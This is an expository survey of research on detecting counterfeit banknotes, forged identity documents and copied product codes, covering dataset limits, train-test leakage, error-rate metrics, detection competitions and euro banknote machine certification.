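Han and Kim (2019), in *Joint Banknote Recognition and Counterfeit Detection Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a small network that takes three images of a note, one in visible light, one in reflected infrared and one with infrared shining through the paper. In a single step, it identifies the denomination and orientation and classifies the note as genuine or counterfeit. The counterfeit images came from the ECB and the US Federal Reserve. The network made no mistakes on the test images, and neither did the two other methods in the comparison.

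The test included only 54 counterfeit euros and 107 counterfeit dollars. Even if these were independent samples, a classifier that rejected every one could still accept about 5% of counterfeit euros and 3% of counterfeit dollars in general. The results for single denominations are much less certain. Three of the 11 types of euro note, including the second-series €50, had only one counterfeit each in the test. Of the counterfeit dollars, 76 were $20 notes and two were $100 notes.

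The task may also have been easier than it sounds. Han and Kim point out that genuine euros have a central strip that is visible in transmitted infrared and missing from the counterfeits. Genuine dollars have a dashed strip in reflected infrared. If every counterfeit in the collection lacked its strip, a network could score 100% by checking only for the strip, but it would then accept a counterfeit that imitated it.

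Han and Kim mapped the parts of each image that influenced the network's classification. For dollars, the standard mapping method highlighted areas near the margin. They regard these areas as irrelevant and offer a new method whose maps look more sensible. But the network may have been using the margin, perhaps because forgers trim their notes differently. Repeating the test with the margins covered would help to show whether it was. Han and Kim also expect accuracy to fall on damaged notes, but they left that test for later.

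Collections of counterfeits are small because few people can legally obtain them. *Anti-Counterfeiting for Polymer Banknotes Based on Polymer Substrate Fingerprinting* (Wang, Toreini and Hao, 2021) reviews earlier methods tested on 5, 13, 27 or 29 counterfeits. One group made its own counterfeits by scanning genuine euros and printing them on an office laser printer. Wang and colleagues object that all such results hold only for the particular counterfeits used. *Identity Document and Banknote Security Forensics* (Centeno, Terrades and colleagues, 2019) reports that no public collections for counterfeit detection existed at the time, so every team built a private one, and in most cases nobody else could reproduce the results.

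### Four numbers per image

The University of California, Irvine (UCI) hosts a "banknote authentication" dataset, but it contains no images, so Centeno and colleagues presumably weren't counting it. According to the documentation of kosmos, a machine-learning library that includes the data, it has 1,372 rows, 762 for genuine items and 610 for forged ones. Each row consists of four numbers and a label.

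*banknote2*, a documentation page for the statistics language R, describes the objects as "banknote-like specimens", which leaves open whether any of them were real money. An industrial camera took greyscale pictures of 400 by 400 pixels at about 660 dots per inch, so each picture shows a square about 15 mm wide. A wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from coarse, reduced each picture to a few summary numbers. These include the variance of the transformed values and measures of how lopsided their distribution is and how extreme its tails are.

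A high score on this data shows that four numbers can separate these specimens. Classifying them is a reasonable exercise for students, but the result can't support claims about currency detectors. Without the pictures, nobody can add a stain or a blur and rerun the test. The rows also have no specimen number, so if several came from the same specimen, users can't keep them together.

Users disagree on the labels. In kosmos, 0 means genuine and 1 means forged, while in *banknote2* 0 means forged and 1 means genuine. Confusing the two conventions doesn't change the accuracy, so the mistake is easy to miss, but it turns every false acceptance into a false rejection.

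### Six photographs of the same note

A public collection with real photographs has since appeared. Ovi, Hossain and Biswas (2025), in *Quantitative Currency Evaluation in Low-Resource Settings through Pattern Analysis*, used it in designing a phone tool for people with impaired sight. The tool is meant to identify Bangladeshi notes, judge their condition and detect counterfeits.

For the first task, they merged three public collections into 82,512 photographs of ten denominations. Because the collections contained identical and nearly identical pictures, they searched for duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that summarises a picture's overall look. If two hashes in the same class differed by five bits or fewer, they kept only one of the pictures. They deserve credit for checking, but a hash that finds copies of a picture can miss separate pictures of the same note.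 Two photographs of a note from different angles will probably have hashes that differ by more than five bits. One of the three sources has "augmented" in its title, so it probably includes rotated or recoloured copies, which a hash can also miss.

The best network reached an F1 score of 0.952 on the merged collection, well below the results on euros, even though there were only ten classes. Handheld photographs vary much more than scans from a cash machine. The ranking of the five networks also depended on the source, with the team's own small network coming first on one collection and last on another.

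To study counterfeits, Ovi and colleagues used NoteShieldBD, a collection of genuine and forged 500 and 1,000 taka notes gathered with the help of law enforcement agencies. Its makers photographed each note from six viewpoints. Two networks reached 99% accuracy. Ovi and colleagues split the images 80:10:10 into training, validation and test sets with the same balance of classes in each, but they don't describe any rule for keeping all six photographs of a note in the same set.

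If the division ignored which note each picture showed, nearly every test picture had a close relative in the training set. Each of the other five pictures had an 80% chance of landing there, so the chance that at least one did is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)^5 = 0.9997$$

A classifier that had learned nothing about forgery but could recognise individual notes by their creases, stains or serial numbers would get 99.97% of the test right by recalling the label of the matching training picture. It could only guess on notes it had never seen. The real networks may well have learned to detect flaws in the printing, but a score of 99% is consistent with either explanation.

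The remedy is to split by note, so that all pictures of one physical note go to the same side. Even then, the test is smaller than it looks, because a classifier that is wrong about one picture of a note is likely to be wrong about the others. A standard correction for n pictures, with m pictures of each note, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between errors on pictures of the same note. If ρ is 0.8, then 600 pictures of 100 notes are worth about 120 independent ones.

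Counterfeits also have to be split by workshop, because forgers print in batches and notes from the same workshop share the same mistakes. Suppose a laboratory has 100 counterfeits from each of ten workshops and randomly assigns 80% of the notes to training. The training set will then contain about 80 notes from every workshop, and the score will measure how well the detector recognises counterfeits from workshops already in its training data. To estimate how well it would recognise those from a new workshop, the laboratory has to train on nine workshops, test on the tenth, and repeat this with each workshop left out in turn. It should report the worst result as well as the average.

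Ovi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tuyen Danh Pham and co-authors that tested fake-note detection across separate data sets, and they say its models generalised well to several currencies. A separate data set is a harder test than a random split, but it tests performance on new forgeries only if its counterfeits come from different sources.

### Altered images of counterfeits

A few researchers have also attacked banknote classifiers directly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Knaup, Holst and Lohweg, 2024) describes an attack on a system that looks for traces of intaglio, a printing method that leaves very fine structures on genuine notes. The system measures these structures with a wavelet transform, a method similar to the one used for the UCI data. The attack starts with an image of a counterfeit and increases the variance of the fine detail until the system accepts it as genuine.

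The altered images look the same as the originals to the eye. The attack left 77% of the pixels unchanged in a lower-quality counterfeit and 86% in a high-quality one. *Fake Money, Real Threat* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes an attack on wavelet-based authentication using AdvGAN, which trains an image generator to produce adversarial examples.

The extra detail in the 2024 attack exists only in the image, and detail that fine is what makes intaglio hard to copy in print. The attack shows a weakness in the classifier's rule, but a print trial would be needed to find out whether a forger could exploit it.

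### Grading wear

Other laboratory work includes worn notes but no counterfeits. In *Deep Learning-Based Multinational Banknote Type and Fitness Classification*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify a note's type and fitness at the same time. They used Indian rupees, Korean won and US dollars, with two or three grades of fitness depending on the note. The combinations of denomination, orientation and fitness make 116 classes. The images came from a commercial counting machine and combine visible light with infrared shining through the note.

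Most errors were in grading a note's fitness rather than identifying its type. In one example, the network graded a visibly stained note as normal, apparently because the note was fairly bright overall. In another, it correctly graded a dollar note as unfit but got the denomination wrong, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the note's poor condition. A third note was so damaged that the network got both wrong. Wear can therefore affect recognition as well as fitness grading.

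Pham and colleagues ran each rupee and won note through the machine several times. This is a good way to measure a machine's consistency, but it creates the same risk of leakage as the six photographs unless all passes of a note stay on the same side of the split. They first trained on half the data and tested on the other half, then trained on four fifths and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose considerably for the two best networks. They credit the larger training set, which is probably part of the reason. But if they split the passes without keeping each note's passes together, leakage would also have increased, because the chance that any other given pass of a test note was in the training set would have risen from 50% to 80%.

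They also trained a network to give each note a fitness value from 1 to 10. The target was the note's average brightness over all its passes, rescaled for each type of note. A good result would therefore show that the network can estimate brightness consistently from one pass, but not that it agrees with a trained person's judgement. Brightness is also a poor measure of tears, holes and small stains.

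Ovi and colleagues took a different approach and wrote a formula for damage. It starts at 1 for a perfect note and subtracts weighted penalties for missing paper, changed colour, damaged edges and corners, lost printed features and the number of damaged areas. They chose the weights by inspection and tried the formula on four notes. In one of them, all 23 printed features that the program looked for were missing because of blur and low contrast, but the note still scored 0.84. The reason lies in the weights. If F is the share of features lost, the penalty is

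$$0.05 \times \ln(1 + F)$$

which can't exceed 0.035. A note could lose every recognisable feature and drop by less than four hundredths. That may be tolerable for a tool that judges whether a shop will take the note, but it would be a bad guide to whether a machine can still authenticate it. The study also kept damage and forgery in separate modules, so it didn't measure how damage affects the 99% accuracy on counterfeits.

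### Fingerprints in polymer notes

Wang and colleagues work around the shortage of counterfeits by checking whether a note is one particular note that the issuer has on record, rather than whether it looks genuine. Printers of polymer banknotes cover clear plastic with white ink, and air bubbles and dried residue make the coating uneven. When lit from behind, the coating shows a random pattern that differs from note to note.

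One method fingerprints a £10 note by scanning a strip of about 19 by 5 mm where nothing is printed over the coating. A filter picks out texture of a chosen size and direction, and the program records two bits at each point of a 32 by 32 grid, which gives a fingerprint of 2,048 bits. Two scans of the same note typically differ in about 3% of the bits, and scans of different notes differ in about 50%. With 33% as the limit for treating two scans as the same note, the method made no errors in 1,000 scans of 100 notes.

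In the signal detection terms used for cashiers, the two groups are about 29 standard deviations apart, compared with roughly 3 for a cashier sorting genuine notes from counterfeits. The comparison flatters the method a little, because the second group consists of other genuine notes and not of forgeries made to match. Neighbouring bits are related, so the 2,048 bits vary only as much as about 900 independent coin tosses would. The chance that an unrelated note falls within the limit is then

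$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{297} \binom{900}{i}\, 2^{-900} \approx 5 \times 10^{-25}$$

where 297 is 33% of 900.

The team tested wear on 20 of the £10 notes. They folded each one in half and kept it in a wallet for three days, then folded it twice and kept it there for another three. The average difference between scans of the same note rose to 5%. Soaking notes in water for two minutes had almost no effect. Defacing banknotes is illegal in Britain, so the team imitated scribbling by laying hairs and fibres on the notes, which raised the typical difference to about 6%. These figures are far below 33%, although an average doesn't show how close the worst folded note came to that level.

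Wang and colleagues tested notes after six days in a wallet, a short time in a banknote's life, and they list years of use among the conditions they haven't tested. The limit could be raised to allow for more wear, since even at 40% the chance of accepting an unrelated note would be only about one in a billion. Worn paper notes may be more difficult because their pattern comes from cotton fibres, which handling disturbs. The method worked slightly better on unworn paper £20 notes than on polymer notes, but the wear tests didn't include paper.

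Fingerprinting requires the issuer to scan every note before releasing it. The issuer could store the fingerprints in a database under the serial numbers, or print each one on its note as a code with a digital signature. A forger could copy the code but would also need plastic with a matching pattern. Wang and colleagues calculate that a forger who knew the whole method and owned the same printing equipment as the issuer would have to make at least 4 × 10²⁴ pieces of coated plastic to expect a match.

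This figure applies to a forger who relies on luck. A cleverer one would try to build the pattern deliberately, by adding and removing ink. The team printed dots on an inkjet and a laser printer, and the smallest were at least ten times the size of the specks in the coating, which is good evidence that a forger with office equipment would fail. The team considers an attack with specialised machinery theoretically possible but extremely unlikely, and did not try one.

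## Competitions on forged identity documents and copied product codes

Like banknote laboratories, researchers who study identity documents mostly use private images, but since 2024 competitions have allowed independent comparisons of their detectors. Each team submits a program, and the organisers run it on documents the team has never seen.

### Fakes in remote document checks

Banks and other online services often ask new customers to photograph an identity document with a phone and take a selfie. Software then judges whether the document is genuine and compares the two faces. A customer who shows the camera a fake in place of the real document is making a presentation attack. One who bypasses the camera and submits an edited file is making an injection attack. Most fakes are of four kinds:

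- A print is a copy of a card on paper or plastic.
- A screen picture is a photograph of a card displayed on a phone, tablet or monitor.
- A composite is a card with another person's portrait or other text pasted over the original.
- A digital edit changes the portrait or a text field, such as the date of birth, in the image file.

After altering a document, forgers often photograph a reprint of it or a screen showing it to hide the traces of the changes, as Ocvirk, Brodarič and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison of Methods for Detecting Recapture Attacks*. Holograms and watermarks are also of little help to detection software, because people check them by handling the card under suitable light, which a single photograph can't reproduce (Tapia, Damer and colleagues, 2024, *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*).

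### Separate error rates for each attack

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for these detectors. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects. They are the false acceptance and false rejection rates under other names, except that testers calculate the first separately for each type of attack k:

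$$\mathrm{APCER}_k = 1 - \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} r_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BPCER} = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N_g} r_i$$

Here N_k is the number of attacks of type k, N_g is the number of genuine documents, and r_i is 1 if the detector classifies image i as an attack and 0 otherwise. The system's overall rate is the rate for its worst attack type, since attackers can choose which type to use. A detector that accepts 4% of 6,000 prints, 2% of 5,000 composites and 30% of 5,000 screen pictures therefore has a rate of 30%, although it accepts only 11.5% of all the attacks.

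Both rates depend on the threshold. The equal error rate is the value at which they coincide. BPCER100 is the share of genuine documents rejected when the threshold lets in 1% of attacks, and BPCER20 and BPCER10 allow 5% and 10%. The identity-card competitions rank entries by a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,\mathrm{BPCER}_{10} + 0.3\,\mathrm{BPCER}_{20} + 0.5\,\mathrm{BPCER}_{100}$$

A perfect detector scores 0, and one that rejects every genuine document scores 100. The organisers pooled all types of attack for the ranking, so a detector can have a low score even if it usually misses one type.

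### Cards from four countries

The 2024 competition tested detectors on 21,000 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico, including 5,000 of genuine cards. The organisers supplied no training data. Five teams submitted eight models, and the organisers added their own baselines. The table gives the competition score in percent.

| Detector | All countries | Chile | Guatemala | Panama | Mexico |
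|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry, from an anonymous team | 74.3 | 59.7 | 46.0 | 37.6 | 76.9 |
| Second model from the company IDVC | 78.6 | 4.3 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 89.1 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 9.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

With the threshold set to let in 1% of attacks, the winning entry rejected 91% of genuine cards. At the same attack rate, IDVC's model rejected 7% of genuine Chilean cards but 97% of Mexican ones. The company is in Santiago, and Chilean cards made up most of its model's training data the following year, so they probably did in 2024 too. A test on Chilean cards alone would have made the model look nearly ready for use. The country scores also overstate performance because each allows a separate threshold, whereas the overall score requires one threshold for all four countries.

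The best baseline was trained on about 268,000 private images of cards from Spain, Chile, Argentina and Costa Rica, and three of the four test countries were not among them. However, the organisers had made the fakes in its training data the same way as those in the test, which the other teams couldn't do, so its lead can't be attributed to more data alone.

Among the weakest models, one built on a public collection of mock documents had an equal error rate of 51%, no better than chance. Two models from another team gave every image the same score.

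### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2025) report the next round in *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*. The competition had two tracks. In the first, every team trained on the same 12,000 images of mock cards and fakes made from them. The best entry had an equal error rate of 11.3% and a score of 40.5. In the second, teams could use any data they had, including private collections of real documents.

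| Detector in the open track | Training data | Equal error rate | Genuine cards rejected when 1% of attacks pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 130,000 genuine documents, 88,000 fakes | 6.4% | 23.0% | 14.8 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 65,000 genuine documents, 203,000 fakes | 6.1% | 23.6% | 14.8 |
| IDVC | About 140,000 images, mostly of Chilean cards | 23.9% | 76.4% | 67.8 |
| Idiap | 48,000 genuine documents, mostly from Switzerland and nearby, 6,000 fakes, and the shared mock cards | 31.9% | 87.7% | 76.4 |

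Incode, an identity-verification company, did far better than the 2024 winner, but a bank using Incode's detector at that strict setting would still turn away 23% of honest applicants with such cards. IDVC also had plenty of images, which suggests that the variety of images matters as well as the number. Panama's cards were the hardest in both tracks, and the shared training set contained none of them.

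The test set had grown to 23,851 images since 2024, although the organisers describe it as unchanged. Their best baseline also scored 14.8 instead of 9.1, so comparisons between the years are approximate. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their results. Seven teams made 49 submissions in the open track, and only each team's best one counted. That favours the winners, though probably only slightly with so many test images.

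The 2026 round added passports. Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2026) report in *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* that more than 63 teams registered and that Incode won both tracks, scoring 27.8 on the shared data and 68.7 in the open track. Facephi, which helped to organise all three rounds, says in its announcement *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* that error rates fell in both tracks. They fell in the shared track, but the best open-track score rose from 14.8 to 68.7. Incode had both of those scores, so the rise is probably due to a harder test rather than worse detectors.

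In the shared track, Incode reports an equal error rate of 8.4% for its own system and a median of about 24% for the field. All the teams had the same training images, so design matters too.

A separate contest in 2026 reversed the operating point. Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* measures the share of attacks a detector accepts when it rejects only 1% of genuine documents, which is closer to what a business worried about losing customers would want to know. It covers seven types of Asian and African document that earlier collections neglected. The organisers printed and photographed many of the digital forgeries to remove the pixel traces that detectors often rely on. D'elia's *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* reports 266 teams and more than 4,100 submissions.

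### Edited portraits and text

*DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest devoted to injection attacks, which the identity-card competitions didn't test. Teams trained on FantasyID, a collection of invented identity cards. To build it, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025, *FantasyID*) designed 13 templates in ten languages and filled in 362 cards with made-up details and photographs of real people from public collections. They printed the cards on plastic and captured each one with two phones and an office scanner. To make forgeries, they used image-editing models to swap the portraits or rewrite text.

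The contest had two hidden tests. One used FantasyID cards, including some with new designs and some edited with a new method. The other contained 20,000 images of real documents from PXL Vision, an identity-verification company, and forgeries made from them. This second test counted for 70% of the final ranking. Of the 26 teams whose programs ran, six beat TruFor, an existing forgery detector that the organisers supplied as a baseline. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

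| Detector | FantasyID | Real documents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, overall winner | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| TruFor | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Sunlight made almost no mistakes on FantasyID's invented cards but many on real documents. UAM-Biometrics did worse than TruFor on FantasyID but better than every other entry on real documents. Across TruFor and the six teams that beat it, the rank correlation between the two tests is only 0.04. This probably understates the correlation across the whole field, because selecting teams by their combined score favours those that did well on only one test. The size of each drop in F1 is also uncertain, because F1 depends on the mix of genuine and forged images.

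A flaw in the training data may have contributed. The Sunlight team noticed that the genuine training images had a JPEG quality setting of 95 and the forged ones 75, so a detector could separate them by compression alone, a shortcut like the metal token on the X-rays. Sunlight compressed its training images at random settings, which should have made this shortcut less useful.

The organisers made some forgeries by adapting a text-editing model to the real documents, changing a single name or date, and blending the new text into its surroundings. No entry did better than chance on these forgeries. The altered area is small, and the blending hides the copy-and-paste traces that TruFor and similar detectors rely on.

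Thresholds chosen on one set of cards also worked poorly on another. Before the contest, Korshunov and colleagues tested four existing detectors on FantasyID without retraining them. They set each threshold so that 10% of forgeries in one set of images passed. With those thresholds, the detectors rejected close to half of the genuine cards in the test images.

### Why researchers use mock documents

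Identity documents contain names, faces, dates of birth and identifying numbers, which are personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Anyone who publishes them needs a legal basis, such as the holder's consent. Consent is hard to obtain from thousands of people, and holders may withdraw it after strangers have copied the files. Boned, Talarmain and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic dataset of ID and Travel Documents*, conclude that nobody can release a public collection of real documents. Authorities also restrict tampering with official documents, which limits researchers making realistic forgeries.

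Companies that check documents hold large private collections, which gives them an advantage in open-track contests. Other researchers mostly rely on mock documents, which differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. Korshunov and colleagues point out that MIDV-500, a widely used collection, began with 50 official specimens from which its makers had digitally removed the word "specimen". The examples labelled genuine had therefore already been edited, and several later collections reuse them. In other collections, the cards labelled genuine have computer-generated faces, so a detector may learn to accept generated faces.

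Even a carefully made plastic mock card is physically a print. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) treats mock cards as attacks when it evaluates two detectors trained on real cards. According to the IJCB PAD ID-Card 2026 website, the competition counts a plastic mock card as genuine in the shared-data track but as a print attack in the open track.

This may also explain a discrepancy in the 2025 figures. The description of the test set lists 8,000 genuine images and 5,969 prints for the shared track, but 5,000 and 8,969 for the open one. The 3,000 images that count as genuine in the shared track and as prints in the open one are probably mock cards. Idiap's detector was trained on the shared data, in which such cards count as genuine. If it accepted all 3,000 in the open track, it would have wrongly accepted 16% of the attacks from these cards alone. That could be one reason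 its equal error rate was 14.1% in the shared track but 31.9% in the open one.

Synthetic data can exaggerate performance even when the labels are consistent. *IDNet* (2024) trained a detector of morphs, portraits that blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. It scored 97.6 on synthetic portraits and between 78.0 and 89.7 on three collections of real ones. *IDNet* suggests using synthetic portraits to choose the best model, then training it on real data. This works only if models rank similarly on synthetic and real data, which they largely didn't in the DeepID contest. Zeng, Tapia and colleagues (2026) also question synthetic collections as benchmarks, after their models failed on cards they hadn't been specifically trained on.

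### Print detail that copies lose

Secure documents and banknotes have backgrounds of very fine lines, which ordinary printers reproduce poorly, so a fake can be detectable even without a pasted portrait. Berenguel Centeno's doctoral thesis from Barcelona, *Analysis of background textures in banknotes and identity documents for counterfeit detection* (2019), presents methods for detecting the resolution lost when someone copies these backgrounds on a commercial printer. One method compares a questioned background with a genuine one by alternating between small areas of each. Another treats counterfeits as anomalies because examples are scarce.

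A forger's copy first loses detail when the original is scanned. At 600 dots per inch, a scanner takes one sample every 0.042 mm. Recording a line pattern takes at least two samples for each pair of line and gap, so the scanner can't faithfully record a pattern that repeats more often than every 0.085 mm. Lines 0.04 mm wide with equal gaps repeat every 0.08 mm, so they would blur together or turn into a false, coarser pattern. A higher-resolution scanner solves this, but more detail is then lost when the forger prints the copy.

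The detector's camera and software also have to preserve fine detail. The baselines in the identity-card competitions shrink every card to 384 by 384 pixels. A standard card is 85.6 mm wide, so each pixel covers about 0.22 mm, and lines that fine disappear from both genuine cards and copies. In the DeepID contest, one team doubled the width and height of the images it gave to TruFor, and the F1 score for locating edited areas rose from 0.616 to 0.700.

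### Copy detection patterns

Some manufacturers print a copy detection pattern on packaging, a dense grid of random black and white squares that is meant to lose detail when copied. The squares are often close to the smallest size the printer can manage. Ink spreads, so even an original differs slightly from its digital template. A forger who scans and reprints the original adds more errors. The checking software compares a photograph of the code with the template and rejects the code if too many squares differ.

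Suppose printing and photographing change a share b of the squares, and the forger misreads a share a of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, a copy differs from the template in

$$e = a + b - 2ab$$

of its squares. With a and b both at 10%, originals differ in 10% of squares and copies in 18%. In a code of 10,000 squares, the standard deviation is only about 0.3 percentage points, so a threshold of 10.7% rejects 1% of originals and practically every copy.

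This protection depends on the forger misreading many squares. A neural network that has learned how ink spreads could recover the template more accurately. If it reduced the misreading rate a to 1%, copies would differ in 10.8% of squares, and the same threshold would accept about 37% of the copies.

Slava Voloshynovskiy's research group has tested whether such copying works on real prints. In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) used codes from two industrial printers, with squares at the smallest size the printers allowed. They used machine learning to make copies so close to the originals that simple measures of similarity weren't enough to tell them apart reliably. Many people had assumed that nobody could copy codes this fine accurately enough.

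That result is evidence against simple comparison with a template, but a trained classifier may still find other differences. *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (2021) tested phone photographs of codes against four kinds of copy and found that a classifier trained only on originals could detect the copies, though the finding covers only those four kinds.

A change of printer or phone can cause as many errors as a better forgery. If another phone's camera raised the difference between originals and their templates from 10% to 11%, the threshold of 10.7% would reject 83% of originals. Raising the threshold to 11.7% would reduce that to 1%, but it would also accept nearly all of the machine-learned copies photographed with the first phone. *Printing variability of copy detection patterns* (2022) found that the choice of printer and paper affects how closely originals match their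 templates.

One remedy is to compare the photograph with a prediction of how the printed code should look, instead of with the ideal template. Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024) tested this with a scanner and several phones in *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*. Using the prediction separated originals from fakes better than using the template, but they concluded that applying the method across many devices would need more research. Researchers were still working on authentication across cameras in 2026, when *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* appeared.

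## Certification tests for euro banknote machines

Central banks have plenty of counterfeits, which researchers struggle to obtain. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries) uses them to test the machines that banks, shops and cash-transport companies want to buy. The tests have legal force under the ECB's 2010 decision, which generally allows a company to pay out deposited notes through a cash machine only if a machine of a type that has passed the tests has classed them as genuine and fit.

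The ECB's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types* divide the machines into two groups. Customer-operated machines include deposit machines, recycling machines that pay out notes from earlier customers, and machines that exchange notes for coins. Staff-operated machines include counters and sorters that process batches of notes. Small devices that signal a suspect note without separating it from the others are on a separate list.

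### Five categories of note

A euro banknote machine must handle each note according to the category it assigns, whereas a research classifier usually only outputs a class. The table gives the rules that *Decision (EU) 2019/2195 of the European Central Bank* (2019) sets for deposit machines that identify the account holder.

| Category | What the machine finds | What happens to the note |
|---|---|---|
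| 1. Not recognised | Foreign money, the wrong image or format, a large folded corner, a missing part or a feeding error | The machine returns it to the customer |
| 2. Suspect counterfeit | A recognisable euro note, but at least one security feature is missing or clearly outside its limits | The machine keeps it, the customer gets no credit, and the operator sends it to the national authorities with the account holder's details |
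| 3. Not clearly authenticated | A recognisable euro note, but poor quality or small deviations prevent the machine from confirming every feature | The machine keeps it, the customer may get credit, and the operator sends it to the national central bank |
| 4a. Genuine and fit | The note passes every check | The customer gets credit, and the machine may pay it out again |
| 4b. Genuine and unfit | The note passes the authenticity checks but fails at least one fitness check | The customer gets credit, and the operator returns it to the national central bank |

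Operators must hand over notes in categories 2 and 3 within 20 working days. The machine keeps those notes even if the customer cancels the deposit.

Categories 1 and 3 are both reject classes. Category 1 is mainly for objects that don't resemble any euro note the machine handles, and category 3 is for notes that are probably genuine but too worn to confirm. The ECB describes category 3 notes as unfit "in most cases". Since January 2020, operators have been able to run category 3 notes through a second tested machine, because too many genuine notes were going to central banks for analysis.

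### What happens in the test

A manufacturer applies to one national central bank for the test, and a pass is valid throughout the euro area. According to the ECB's *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine*, the manufacturer must first state which denominations, series and feeding orientations the machine accepts, which security features it checks, and how it checks them. The user manual must explain how often to clean the sensors and how to look up the software version.

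The counterfeit test uses a standard test deck, a fixed collection of notes that the testers feed through every machine. The deck contains genuine notes, typical counterfeits found in circulation, and "additional documents", which are imitations that the Eurosystem makes to reproduce certain properties of real notes. A national central bank may add counterfeits that are common in its country. The testers cover every denomination, series and orientation that the machine supports.

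The testers then feed machines that check fitness a set of genuine notes with defects similar to those from daily use. In a third test, for customer-operated machines, they check that the machine records the correct account holder for every note in categories 2 and 3.

| Items fed in | Pass mark | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits and imitations | None in category 4a or 4b | All |
| Counterfeits | At least 90% in category 2 or 3 | Deposit machines that identify the customer |
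| Genuine notes in the counterfeit test | At least 90% in category 4a | All |
| Genuine notes in the counterfeit test | At most 1% outside categories 4a and 4b | Customer-operated |
| Denominations, series or orientations that the machine doesn't support | All rejected | All |
| Unfit genuine notes | At most 5% in category 4a | Those that check fitness |

### How strict the pass marks are

The pass marks for the counterfeits in the deck are demanding. A machine that rejects 1% of genuine notes and accepts one counterfeit in 1,000 has a sensitivity d′ of 2.33 + 3.09 = 5.4, if its scores follow bell-shaped curves of equal spread, compared with 2.84 for the average rates of the Dutch and German cashiers. Even this machine would have only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials with counterfeits. The hypothetical machine that accepts 4.7% of counterfeits would have less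 than a 1% chance of making no mistakes in just 100 trials.

The published procedures don't give the size of the deck, which makes the 1% limit harder to interpret. With 1,000 genuine notes, a machine that wrongly rejects 1.5% in the long run would still pass about 12% of the time by chance. The results from feeding the same note in four orientations aren't independent, so chance could matter more than this figure suggests.

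The marks are much less strict for worn notes. The 1% limit applies to the genuine notes in the counterfeit test, and a machine has to class at least 90% of those as fit, so few of them can be badly worn. The fitness test includes unfit notes but counts only those that the machine classes as fit, so a machine could put every unfit note in category 2, as a suspected counterfeit, and still pass. At a threshold of 0.674, the hypothetical machine rejects 1% of new notes and 9.2% of worn ones, and none of the published marks would penalise it for the second figure. Wrongly rejecting a worn note matters little to the central bank, because the note was due for withdrawal anyway. It may matter more to the customer, who gets no credit until someone has examined the note.

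Staff-operated machines have no 1% limit. They could in principle fail to authenticate up to 10% of the genuine notes in the counterfeit test, presumably because an employee is there to deal with them.

Deposit machines may also put up to 10% of counterfeits in category 1 and hand them back. A forger could then feed the same note in again. If a machine accepts a share a of counterfeits on each attempt and returns a share r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it eventually accepts a given counterfeit is

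$$P = a + ra + r^2a + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

If a machine accepts a forged note 4.7% of the time and returns it 10% of the time, someone who reinserts the note whenever it is returned has a 5.2% chance of getting it accepted. With ten attempts on a machine that returns every rejected note, the chance is 38%. Keeping suspect notes therefore removes most of the benefit of trying again, and recording the account holder makes each attempt risky. Tests of the classifier alone would not measure this useful defence.

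The Bank of England also tests machines and publishes a list of those that pass. The manufacturer reports in Vending International's *Suzohapp machine passes Bank of England test* that its machine accepted 100% of genuine pound notes in a recognition test and passed a separate counterfeit test. The percentage is hard to judge without the number of notes, because a perfect score on 300 notes would still be compatible with a long-run rejection rate of 1%.

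### Retests, updates and delisting

A pass lasts for a year from the end of the month of the test, and a machine must pass a retest each year to stay on the ECB's list. Any update that affects its core functions requires a new test, and central banks can ask for extra tests. The ECB promptly removes a machine from the list if it fails a retest or its manufacturer refuses one. Under the 2010 decision, the ECB also removes a machine that becomes unable to detect every counterfeit known to the Eurosystem, which is a broader requirement than passing the test deck. The Eurosystem informs manufacturers of new counterfeit threats "as appropriate" so that they can adapt their machines.

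The lists record the hardware, software and deck version for every test. In the ECB's *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* (2026), Diebold Nixdorf's CINEO C4060, a recycling machine, passed with software version 1065 on 27 January 2026 and with version 1066 on 12 February. By contrast, the team that tested altered road signs on four cars didn't say which models it used.

Operators must run each machine with the factory settings that passed the test, unless they agree stricter ones with their central bank. So they can't lower the authenticity threshold after certification, even if customers complain about rejected notes. National central banks can inspect machines without warning, subject to national law, and take away samples of processed notes to check.

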